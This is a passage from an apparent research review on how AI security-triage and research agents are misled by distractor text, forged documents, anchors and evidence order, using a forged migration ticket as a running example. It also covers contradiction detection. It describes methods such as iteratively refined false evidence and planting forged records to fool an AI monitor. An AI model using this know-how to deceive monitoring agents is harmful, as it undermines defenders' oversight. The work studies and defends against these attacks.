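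An agent could therefore have the same error rate on padded logs as on unpadded ones but dismiss different alerts. An intruder would find this hard to exploit without first testing the padding on the same model.

The padding had no connection to the questions, so these results don't show that newer models resist closely related passages. In one variation with more closely related material, GPT-5.4 first answered 20 other questions from the same test set, and its answers were then less stable than after random web pages or invented words. Resemblance to the question therefore probably still matters, but the size of its effect on current models is unknown.

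### Padded logs and false stories

An intruder could surround the database export with odd but harmless events, such as failed logins from travelling staff or a printer contacting an unfamiliar server. These events are distractors rather than ambiguity-increasing deception, unless they make another explanation of the export more plausible.

Measurements of uncertainty are also mixed. The entropy of the model's output rose as Lee and colleagues added up to ten closely related passages, which fits the idea that extra material makes an investigating model hesitate. But this entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and a model can be unsure how to word its conclusion without being unsure whether the evidence shows theft or migration. In the study by Rodionov and colleagues, unrelated text raised stated confidence. Padding might slow an investigation or end it early, depending on what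 the intruder adds.

A loss of accuracy is also weak evidence of whether a model would believe a forgery. In Kukreja and colleagues' running example, a model has to complete a sentence naming the capital of Germany. Adding a remark about computers before this sentence lowers the score for "Berlin" by 2.3, and adding the false statement that the capital is Munich lowers it by 2.6. The two additions are almost equally harmful by that measure, but only the false statement offers another answer. In triage, who benefits from an error depends on its direction, and a model confused by padding may escalate a harmless alert or dismiss a real one. None of these experiments tested security verdicts.

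A model that resists distractors will not necessarily resist a cover story. A model that discarded every irrelevant record would still keep the migration ticket, because it names the right database and the right night. Training a model to find the most helpful passage could even help the intruder, because the ticket was written to be that passage.

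## Experiments that add fabricated documents

A fabricated document, such as a forged ticket, offers the model a different answer as well as taking up room in its context. Researchers test the effect by giving a model such a document and counting how often the model adopts its answer. The early tests mostly used documents that contradicted something the model had learned in training, which is one kind of knowledge conflict.

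### A document against the model's memory

The experimenter first asks a factual question with no document to get the model's own answer, then asks it again with a passage that contradicts that answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests the simplest version on 31 open models. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland.

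Two early results seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) recounts that when Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a wrong name into a passage, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, since the other details in a passage with one name swapped still fit the original name. Consistent with this explanation, when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the false answer became more probable in all 31 models. Rewording the question could also shift the outcome by tens of percentage points, so a single rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves in general.

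*ClashEval* (2024) measured how often models followed wrong documents and how often they rejected right ones. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus's greater resistance to wrong documents was not simply a general reluctance to change its answer.

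*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) summarises the results of ConflictBank, a test set that Su and colleagues built in 2024. Models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with their existing beliefs. Plausible contradictions confused them more than blatant errors did. Heuer described much the same preference for agreeable evidence in human analysts.

Current models almost always follow a single false statement in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films and books. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 98.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 99.1%. When the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%, and to about 71% for the best-known facts. On a sample of the questions, telling the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document might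 contain errors cut the rates to 6.1% and 7.6%. The 98% figure therefore mostly reflects how the models interpreted the request. A person who reads a sentence naming a film's director and is then asked who directed the film might also assume they were meant to use the sentence.

Telling a model to rely only on what it knows protects it less against a plausible contradiction than against an implausible one. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models this instruction and then showed them a passage. If a model believed that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible, and 33.7% when it was plausible.

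### Why memory offers little protection in an investigation

All these tests set a document against something the model is supposed to have learned in training. An agent triaging the database export has no such knowledge of what happened on that server last night, because no training data could contain it. A model that lacks the knowledge being tested can also appear to prefer the document. Fouilhé and colleagues saw this in some of their smaller models on questions about who wrote a book, which those models could not answer even without a document.

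General knowledge still helps a little. The agent may know that attackers give their scripts innocent names, and it should doubt a ticket claiming that database software routinely sends customer records to unknown addresses. But a ticket saying that the company planned a migration for that night doesn't contradict anything the agent has learned. If told to trust its own knowledge, the agent could rely only on how often such alerts turn out to be attacks. So the high rates at which models follow a document are probably a better guide to alert triage than the low ones.

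### Evidence revised until it is hard to refute

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to create false evidence containing nothing that a model could recognise as wrong. Their method, MisBelief, starts from genuine news articles in eight fields, including health, technology and sport. GPT-4.1 turns the articles into false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradict the facts, and medium ones mix accurate context with invented details. Hard ones stay close to the article but shift its logic or omit context so that the conclusion changes. The set has 4,800 claims, with 200 per level in each field.

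GPT-4.1 then plays three roles:

1. The planner drafts several pieces of evidence for the claim.
2. The reviewer looks for anything in each draft that conflicts with widely known facts.
3. The refiner rewrites the draft to remove those conflicts while keeping the false message.

The last two steps repeat until the reviewer accepts the draft or the rounds run out. The model under test reads the claim with the finished evidence and rates its belief from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

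On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence. The planner's first drafts of false evidence lowered it to 1.72, but one round of revision raised it to 3.57, and three rounds raised it to 3.91. The false evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions in response to 800 requests for advice, often replacing a cautious suggestion with a riskier one.

Across the seven models tested, belief rose by an average of 93%, but that percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. GPT-5's rating doubled on a scale from 1 to 5, but the same shift on a scale from 0 to 4 would have tripled it. Distance along the scale is a clearer measure. GPT-5 moved about half the scale's length, from well below the midpoint to well above it.

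The effect varied by subject. Given the final evidence, GPT-5 rated the hardest health claims 3.21 and the hardest sports claims 4.08, though it had also started lower on health. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can check a health claim against its general medical knowledge, whereas a sports claim may concern a single match. A claim about what happened on one server on one night is more like the sports claim.

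### A warning about intent

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose having a second model, the analyst, read each piece of evidence first, infer what its author wants the reader to believe, and place a warning in front of it, without trying to refute it. On the hardest claims, this lowered GPT-5's belief rating from 3.91 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, to 3.37 with GPT-5 and to 3.51 with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and a defender cannot count on using the same model that did so. Even with GPT-4.1, the rating stayed well above the original 1.94.

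A more serious problem is that the analyst may only be detecting support for a claim, which honest evidence also provides. To show that intent is recognisable, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each piece of evidence supported or opposed its claim, and it identified support in about 99% of cases. But a genuine migration ticket explains the export just as a forged one does. The main results for the remedy cover only false claims, so a warning that made the model less likely to accept any claim, true or false, would also have looked effective. To judge the remedy's value in triage, a defender would have to run the analyst on genuine tickets as well and count the harmless alerts it kept open.

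### What a reasonable reader should have believed

GPT-5 may not have made a mistake. It was given a claim and several credible documents supporting it, with none against it. The documents were all forged, but GPT-5 couldn't look anything up and had no way to detect this. By Bayes' rule, the probability it assigned to the claim should have risen, provided that such documents are more common for true claims than for false ones.

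Experts recruited by Wan and colleagues also found the documents convincing. They gave the evidence an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5 and judged 89.5% of it credible. The experts rated the evidence while the models rated the claim, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the experts' ratings give little reason to think that a careful person's rating of the claim would have stayed near 1.94.

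*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that merely disagree with a model's answer from messages that supply new information. A good investigator resists mere disagreement but weighs new information, which is what MisBelief supplies. A model that never changed its mind would do very well on MisBelief but be useless for triage, because it would dismiss genuine tickets along with forged ones.

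The objection also applies to the tests that use a single false sentence. *ClashEval* partly avoids it by counting both accepting false evidence and rejecting correct evidence as errors, so a model that always trusts or always doubts the evidence does not score well. MisBelief could similarly add true claims with genuine evidence and measure whether models' belief rises more for those than for the false claims. Tests can also leave the correct information where the model can find it, so that a model that accepts the fabricated document has failed to check it.

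*Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used invented statistics and case studies to support false claims. But its prompt instructs the model to begin its answer with the planted view and argue for it. This makes the attack a prompt injection, so its success does not show how persuasive the evidence was.

### False conclusions in research reports

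A deep-research agent searches the web repeatedly, takes notes and writes a long report, so it can check what it reads. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven such systems on 100 research tasks in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* Six were open-source setups that combined two agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. The seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research.

For each task, the researchers devised one false conclusion and confirmed by hand that it was false. In a chemistry task, the false conclusion was that a 2024 release of a simulation program had added a setting that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups already used it. A model then wrote supporting documents in four styles, attributed to institutions of high, medium or low prestige. Five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept the 5,933 that all five identified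 as false and passed a manual check. They added these to the agents' search results without publishing anything online.

When a fabricated document was planted, an average of 54.7% of reports from the six open-source setups endorsed its false conclusion, not counting reports that only mentioned or rebutted it. No report reached that conclusion without the planted document. The three models used in these setups were among the five that had judged every document false when asked to check, but they often didn't recognise the falsehood during a longer task.

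The researchers then varied the source, the timing and the number of documents. The averages for the six open-source setups were:

| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Style | Academic paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Prestige of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| When the document appeared | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, last search 85.5% |
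| Number of documents | One 54.7%, three 61.0%, five 58.3% |

The timing of the document mattered most, while its position within a list of search results made almost no difference. The 85.5% figure is for documents that arrived with the last search results, when the agent could not search again, so it is open to the same objection as MisBelief. The 40.5% figure, for documents in the first search, better measures failure to check because the agent had the rest of the investigation to do it.

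Gemini was more sensitive to the source. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the institution was prestigious and 8% when it was obscure. This sensitivity would do little against the database intruder, whose ticket is in the company's own ticket system under a real administrator's name.

Extra documents added little in the open-source setups, although Gemini's rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) also found that most of the effect came from the first document. Models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. Small gains are desirable if all the documents have one author, but they don't prove that the models noticed the common origin, because most of the models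 that would accept the claim had already done so after one document.

An agent can also avoid a false conclusion by never finding the document. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76% of those. With Qwen3.5, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 51% of those. The overall adoption rates, 55% and 50%, are close despite these differences. For triage, the adoption rate after retrieval matters more, because an intruder can make retrieval very likely by putting the server's name and the time of the export in the ticket.

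Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. With no defence, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion. A prompt to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable sources supported it reduced the range to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for one of the three models the combination did worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

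The objection about unopposed evidence mostly doesn't apply to this design, because the agents could keep searching. But the fabricated claims were sometimes hard to check. For example, there may be no web page stating that an invented software setting doesn't exist, so an agent would have to notice that no independent source mentions it.

### False summaries beside true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) removes that difficulty by keeping the true answer available in every task. Each of its 100 tasks is a business question that an agent can answer only by combining records. In one, the agent must identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records, such as certificate expiry dates and arrival times, lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then add a short trade review that names Orison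 Fabrication and leave all the other documents in place.

That one document reduced accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On average, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer in 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the false document.

The researchers attribute the failure partly to the agent ending its search too early. Suppose an agent has read the false summary and needs *m* more searches to find records that refute it. Before each search, it stops with probability *s* and gives the summary's answer. Its chance of adopting the false answer is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. With invented values of *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 4, that is 76%, even if the agent never misjudges a record it has read. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops before using the budget it has.

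GPT-5.4's behaviour partly fits this account. The false summary cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, even though it was allowed 100 steps. It retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks with the summary, compared with 45 without it. But stopping early was not the only cause of its false answers. In two of three cases the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

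Further tests on GPT-5.4 changed what it received:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search tool, with the false summary among the documents | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify the answer | 28 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust records over summaries | 67 |
| Search tool, with a true report replacing one chain of records | 63 |
| All the task's records at once, with the false summary | 91 |
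| All the task's records at once, without the false summary | 100 |

With all the records in front of it, GPT-5.4 answered 91 tasks correctly, including at least 59 of the 68 on which it had switched to the false answer. This is the best evidence against the claim that believing the summary was reasonable, because the model's own answers from the full evidence contradicted the summary. One could still defend trusting a published summary to save time, but the task did not require saving time.

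The instruction to trust records over summaries worked well partly because it described the attack, so the researchers treat it as a test of what the model can do rather than as a fair defence. It would also be hard to apply to the database export, where the ticket is itself a record. A document's apparent authority was also of little help in judging whether to trust it. Presenting the false claim as a hedged, anonymous forum post reduced switching from 84% to 54%, but presenting it as an official audit report left the rate about the same as for the trade review.

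In a real investigation, it is harder to supply all the relevant records at once, because somebody has to decide in advance which ones are relevant. If Canale's system supplied the migration ticket with an alert but not the server inventory, the model would have a plausible explanation and nothing to check it against, as GPT-5 did in MisBelief.

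## Experiments on anchors and the order of evidence

A model's estimate can move towards a number or suggested answer it has already seen, called an anchor, even if the source is obviously irrelevant. Unlike a fabricated document, an anchor need not give the model a reason to believe something false. The order of evidence can also influence a model's answer if the model gives a record more weight because it came first. Both effects could matter in alert triage, where the agent reads the alert's title and severity label before any log records.

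### How to measure an anchor's pull

The standard way to test for anchoring is to ask the same question after a high number and after a low one. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people the number 10 or 65 and asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people given 10 and 45% for people given 65.

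The anchoring index divides the shift in the answers by the distance between the anchors:

index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors, which here is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues note in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) that tests on people usually give 0.4 to 0.6.

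A random number, like any other distractor, has a likelihood ratio of 1. But it shifts the model's answer in a predictable direction, so whoever picks the number can control that direction.

### Results for language models

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models with two designs. In the first, the model says whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the quantity. In the second, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about the weight of a pelican. The anchor clearly affected GPT-4o on 36.7% of questions in the first design and 12.8% in the second. Some of that difference is reasonable, since someone who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords probably has a reason for picking 2,500.

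Valencia-Clavijo adapted the United Nations experiment for six small, old open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and averaged all the answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability each model gave them. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 increased this average by a median of 7.17 points. The increase in people was 20 points, but that figure comes from a single question. Llama-2-7B's answers sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

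Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions, each after a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. For a stricter control, they replaced the number with a string of X's, so any difference came from the number, not the extra sentence. On average, all four models' answers moved towards the anchor, whether it was low or high.

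*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models on 50 factual questions, with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The prompt attributed the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. Numbers attributed to the generator had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

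The table puts some of these results on roughly the same scale. The figures for Owusu and colleagues are the sum of the shifts towards the two anchors, as a share of the range of options. Jhang's index uses logarithms.

| Who answered | Anchor | Index | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Random number, then comparison | 0.36 | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Six small, old models (median) | Random number, then comparison | 0.13 | Valencia-Clavijo |
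| GPT-4o | Comparison | 0.34 | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Comparison | 0.28 | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Comparison | 0.46 | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Irrelevant number | 0.34 | Owusu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Comparison | 0.39 | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Irrelevant number | 0.09 | Owusu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | Random number, then comparison | 0.04 | Jhang |
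| Qwen3-8B | Random number, then comparison | 0.95 | Jhang |

The same Llama model has an anchoring score of 0.39 in one study and 0.09 in another, so the design of the test can matter as much as the choice of model. Part of the gap may arise because Huang and colleagues averaged absolute values, which counts shifts away from the anchor as anchoring too.

GPT-6.1 Sol's resistance is also hard to interpret, because a preliminary check suggested that it already knew many of the answers, and a model that knows the answer doesn't need to rely on an anchor. The check raised no such concern about Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Sonnet's result is better evidence that a newer model can ignore a random number. An agent investigating the database export has a harder task because it doesn't know the answer.

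Models differ in how susceptible they are to anchors, even on the same task. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario, while the other models gave the same price whatever the anchor. Reasoning models were anchored less in the tests by Huang and colleagues and in the price negotiations that Takenami, Huang and colleagues simulated in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025).

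Simple changes to the prompt did not reliably help. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully about the question, the share of affected questions rose slightly in both.

### Unsure models and trusted advice

Owusu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. Arithmetic may explain some of this, since evidence that halves the odds lowers a probability of 67% to 50%, but lowers a probability of 99% only to 98%. Whatever the cause, an anchor should do the most damage to borderline alerts, which most need careful investigation.

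An anchor can also be a suggested answer. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two options was better for someone facing an everyday decision. The prompt marked one option as the current state of affairs, the default on a form, or the choice of an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The first two labels were described in the prompt as random and had no confirmed effect, but the adviser's recommendation shifted the judgment by more than 5 percentage points in every model.

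This is broadly how a sensible reader should behave if the adviser exists. A severity label is harder to classify because it may record an analyst's assessment or just a detection rule's default setting. A model that treats the default as an assessment will give it too much weight.

### Where the anchor acts inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Huang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions with and without the anchor. They copied internal activity from one run into the other, a piece at a time, to see which pieces changed the answer. Activity linked to the anchor affected the answer only before the middle layers. This suggests that the anchor acts while the model is still combining words into basic meanings.

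Owusu and colleagues found that where an anchor takes effect inside a model depends on the model family. They scored the connections between a model's components by how much each helped the anchor's option compete with the right answer. In the two Llama models the influential connections began in the early layers, but in the two Qwen models they were in the middle and later layers. The early effect that Huang and colleagues saw may therefore be partly a feature of Llama.

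Sets of connections accounted for the anchoring effect much better than sets of individual components did, so there may be no single faulty part to remove. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most influential connections. Connections identified with one kind of anchor recovered the effect of the other almost as well, which suggests that both kinds influence the answer through a common route.

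Blocking that route might stop a model from using numbers it needs from its prompt. A repair might also not survive further training, because the strongest connections differed between each base model and its instruction-trained version, and those found in one version sometimes worked poorly in the other. These findings cover only numbers in small models, and a verbal suggestion such as "planned migration" may take a different route.

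### The same evidence in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of evidence doesn't matter, because multiplying the odds by the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. Researchers can therefore present the same evidence in two orders and treat a systematic difference in the verdicts as error. In *Same evidence, different judgments (2026)*, researchers swap the order of an image or recording and a text that contradicts it, keeping everything else fixed. They also swap the labels A and B on the answers, in case a model prefers one letter.

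Psychologists call giving extra weight to early information the primacy effect. *On Psychology of AI (2025)* traces it to Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments, in which people read a list of someone's traits and formed an impression mainly from the first few. The opposite, giving extra weight to the latest information, is the recency effect.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like? (2026)* gives direct evidence of primacy in models. The researchers placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral text. The evidence changed the stated belief most when it came first, in Qwen3 and in most versions of another model, Ibis0.

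Order effects can be large. *What Counts as Evidence? (2026)* measured effects of 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points in two models with 27 billion parameters. The researchers tested whether organising the facts by source helped, and included a sham version of the remedy as a control. The sham alone cut the effects to 16.0 and 11.7 points. Without such a control, researchers could easily credit a remedy with an improvement that almost any change to the prompt would have produced.

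*CLIMB (2026)* tested GPT-5.6 on diagnosing simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. The model identified the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one. The model chose its own questions, which tended to stay on the first condition, so the result is not purely an effect of order. An alert agent also chooses its next search after reading the opening information, so the test matches its situation fairly closely.

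*From Hindsight to Foresight (2026)* reports that presenting the same clinical facts in reverse order lowered a diagnostic score from 70.3 to 44.3 across 100 cases. That drop may exaggerate the order bias, because the score appears to reward reaching the diagnosis early. If so, even a perfect reasoner would lose points when the most useful facts came last.

The type of information matters as well as its position. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) moved a laboratory result to the second, fifth or last turn of a ten-turn case. Striking results led models to answer immediately, even when they had been told to wait. Answering early led to many more errors when the disease was one that laboratory results don't usually identify.

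Models that grade other models' work show order effects too. Valencia-Clavijo cites studies in which the order of the candidate answers affected the verdict, and in which a model's earlier ratings influenced its later ones.

The first item does not always have the most influence. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a fabricated document misled research agents most often when it came last, though the agents then had no further chance to check it.

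The evidence is mixed on whether a model then keeps its first conclusion. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning (2026)*, 65.6% of first diagnoses that were not fully correct stayed that way. However, *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models (2026)* found no significant rise in confidence when three models built on their own earlier answers.

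### What an alert agent reads first

None of these experiments asked a model to judge a security alert, so applying their results to alert triage is an inference. The closest experiment is in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026), where seven models decided whether to permit 98 proposed agent actions. Reordering the same evidence changed 17–91% of the decisions for six of the models and 7% for the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates may differ for triage because permitting an action is a different task from judging an alert.

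The alert's title and severity label normally come from the company's own detection rules, so the intruder cannot word them directly, but the title and label could still act as anchors. If a rule marks the database export "low severity" based only on the volume of data, and the agent can see that volume in the log, the label adds no new evidence. An agent that counts the label and the volume as separate evidence makes the same mistake as one that treats three notes by one author as independent.

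A neutral title might do less harm than one that suggests an explanation. In *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases when the opening included symptoms common to both conditions, and in 37% when it described only the first. By analogy, the title "unusually large read" may keep both theft and migration open as explanations because it fits both, whereas "possible maintenance activity" favours one from the start.

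If the system sorts records by time, the agent may read the intruder's own text first. The forged ticket dates from the previous afternoon and the export from 02:10, so the agent would read the ticket's explanation before the record of the export. If the agent gives more weight to what it reads first, the intruder gains from preparing the cover story in advance. Reversing the order isn't a safe fix, because it could help the intruder if the agent gives more weight to what it reads last.

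A defender can test a particular agent by running the same alerts with the records in both orders, and with the severity label raised, lowered or removed. Each version needs several runs, since a model's verdict can change even when its input doesn't. A consistent difference in verdicts between the two orders would be an error. A difference caused by the severity label is harder to judge, because a label that reflects somebody's real assessment should have some influence on the verdict.

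## Tests of whether models notice contradictions

A false story often conflicts with some true record, so an investigator may be able to catch a forgery without knowing how often intruders forge tickets. Suppose the migration ticket says that M. Reyes approved the work yesterday. The staff directory, which covers past and present employees, lists Reyes's badge number as 20817. The badge log shows that the holder of badge 20817 left the company three weeks ago. The ticket doesn't mention a badge and the badge log doesn't give a name, so the agent can find the conflict only by combining all three records.

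To use the conflict, an agent has to notice that something is inconsistent, find the inconsistency in those three records, and decide which of them to trust. It also has to report the problem, even though it was asked only to triage an alert. Researchers mostly test these four abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Detecting and locating a conflict

Two benchmarks from 2024 started much of this work. WikiContradict collected real contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had tagged, and ContraDoc inserted contradictions into real documents. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often missed the inserted contradictions in longer texts.

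About three quarters of WikiContradict's conflicts set one statement directly against another. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built harder conflicts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two things by a relation. They took clusters of up to 15 linked facts and had OpenAI's o3-mini write facts that conflicted with them. A single-step conflict needs only one new fact, such as a different father for the same person. A multi-step conflict needs two or three. For example, one original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins includes Novo Jardim, and the new facts are that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. To see the conflict, a reader has to know that neighbouring states don't overlap. The researchers discarded weak examples and had another model turn the original and new facts into prose.

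Across 1,080 pairs of texts, five models detected a conflict 64.5% of the time on average but correctly located it only 40.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 55.0%. Multi-step conflicts were harder to detect and to locate.

Location is harder partly because of the scoring. A model gets credit for detection if it recognises that the texts conflict, but for location it has to identify every conflicting passage. Some pairs contain up to four conflicts, which makes detection easier and location harder. Every pair contains at least one, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% for detection. The location scores are therefore better evidence that a model compared the texts. They also matter more to an analyst, who would have to repeat the search if told only that the records were inconsistent.

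Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 190 WikiContradict examples. It detected 75.2% of the explicit contradictions and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and some later ones are much better at combining facts. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini recognised 99% of contradictory sets of statements about the positions of fictional places, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But those models received only the relevant statements. An agent given the ticket, the directory entry and the badge record might well spot the problem, but in practice it first has to find those three among everything else.

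### The cost of comparing many records

With *n* records there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. An investigation with 200 records has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. The table gives estimates of how long a language model would take to check them and how many false alarms it would raise. The times assume a speed of 490 pairs in 73 seconds, which As Sami and colleagues achieved with GPT-5.1 by running ten requests at once. The false alarms assume the 2.3% rate that Zahweh and colleagues measured on passages from PDF files. Both figures come from pairs, so applying them to groups of three is a guess.

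| What the model checks | Combinations | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 19,900 | 49 minutes | 450 |
| Every triple | 1,313,400 | 54 hours | 30,000 |
| Pairs that include the ticket | 199 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Triples that include the ticket | 19,701 | 49 minutes | 450 |

Most log records are unrelated, so the real false-alarm rate might be lower. Even at a tenth of that rate, checking every triple would produce about 3,000 false alarms for one alert. Google's agent takes an average of 60 seconds per investigation.

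To avoid most comparisons, As Sami and colleagues compared only similar texts. In one test, they planted 100 contradictions among 1,755 clauses from a local government's staff policies, which form more than 1.5 million pairs. Software matched each clause with the 25 that seemed most likely to conflict with it, leaving about 31,000 pairs. A small model then cut these to 490, which included 92 of the planted contradictions.

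GPT-5.1 then judged the remaining pairs. Given only the two clauses, it found 81 contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of context on either side, it found 76 contradictions and raised 5 false alarms. There were fewer false alarms because the context often showed that one clause was an exception to the other. These counts exclude alarms caused by the planting itself. Contradictions between documents were harder to catch, and the models tested found only 55–59% of those that spanned two policies, compared with 82–94% of those within one.

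The model was worse at detecting contradictions when it had search tools. Its score, which combines missed contradictions and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.69. The researchers suggest that the tools brought in unrelated text that the model used to explain the conflict away. An intruder's cover story would deliberately give the model text it could use in the same way.

Zahweh and colleagues applied a similar check to documents as users added them to a searchable collection. GPT-4o-mini caught 78.7% of the conflicting passages and wrongly flagged 9 of 396 harmless pairs. It typically missed pairs that were identical apart from one name or number, because it detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. This matters for forged tickets, where a single name might be the only false detail.

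Filtering by similarity also misses some contradictions. Only 84.2% of the real Wikipedia contradictions were similar enough to pass the filter, so the filter and the model together would have caught 59.5%. The filter would probably do much worse on the Reyes case, since the ticket and the badge log have almost no words in common and tickets are most similar to other tickets.

Following names and numbers across systems may work better for logs. The agent could take the approver's name from the ticket, look up the badge number, and search the badge log for it. That takes two queries, but the agent has to think of checking the approver. It would have to do the same for the server, the account and anything else in the ticket that another system records.

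### Deciding which record to trust

A model that finds a conflict still has to work out which side is false. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with other sources. This method picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% for asking the model directly and 53.4% for choosing at random. Authority and recency carried the most weight. Both would favour the forged ticket, which is in the company's official system and is newer than the record of Reyes's departure. A more useful criterion would be who could have written each record, since someone using a stolen administrator account can create tickets but probably can't edit the badge log.

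Counting sources can mislead too. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, told four models where their sources conflicted and asked them to answer again. Among questions with detected conflicts, this corrected 37–74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. In one of the latter cases, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several apparently authoritative documents contradicted it.

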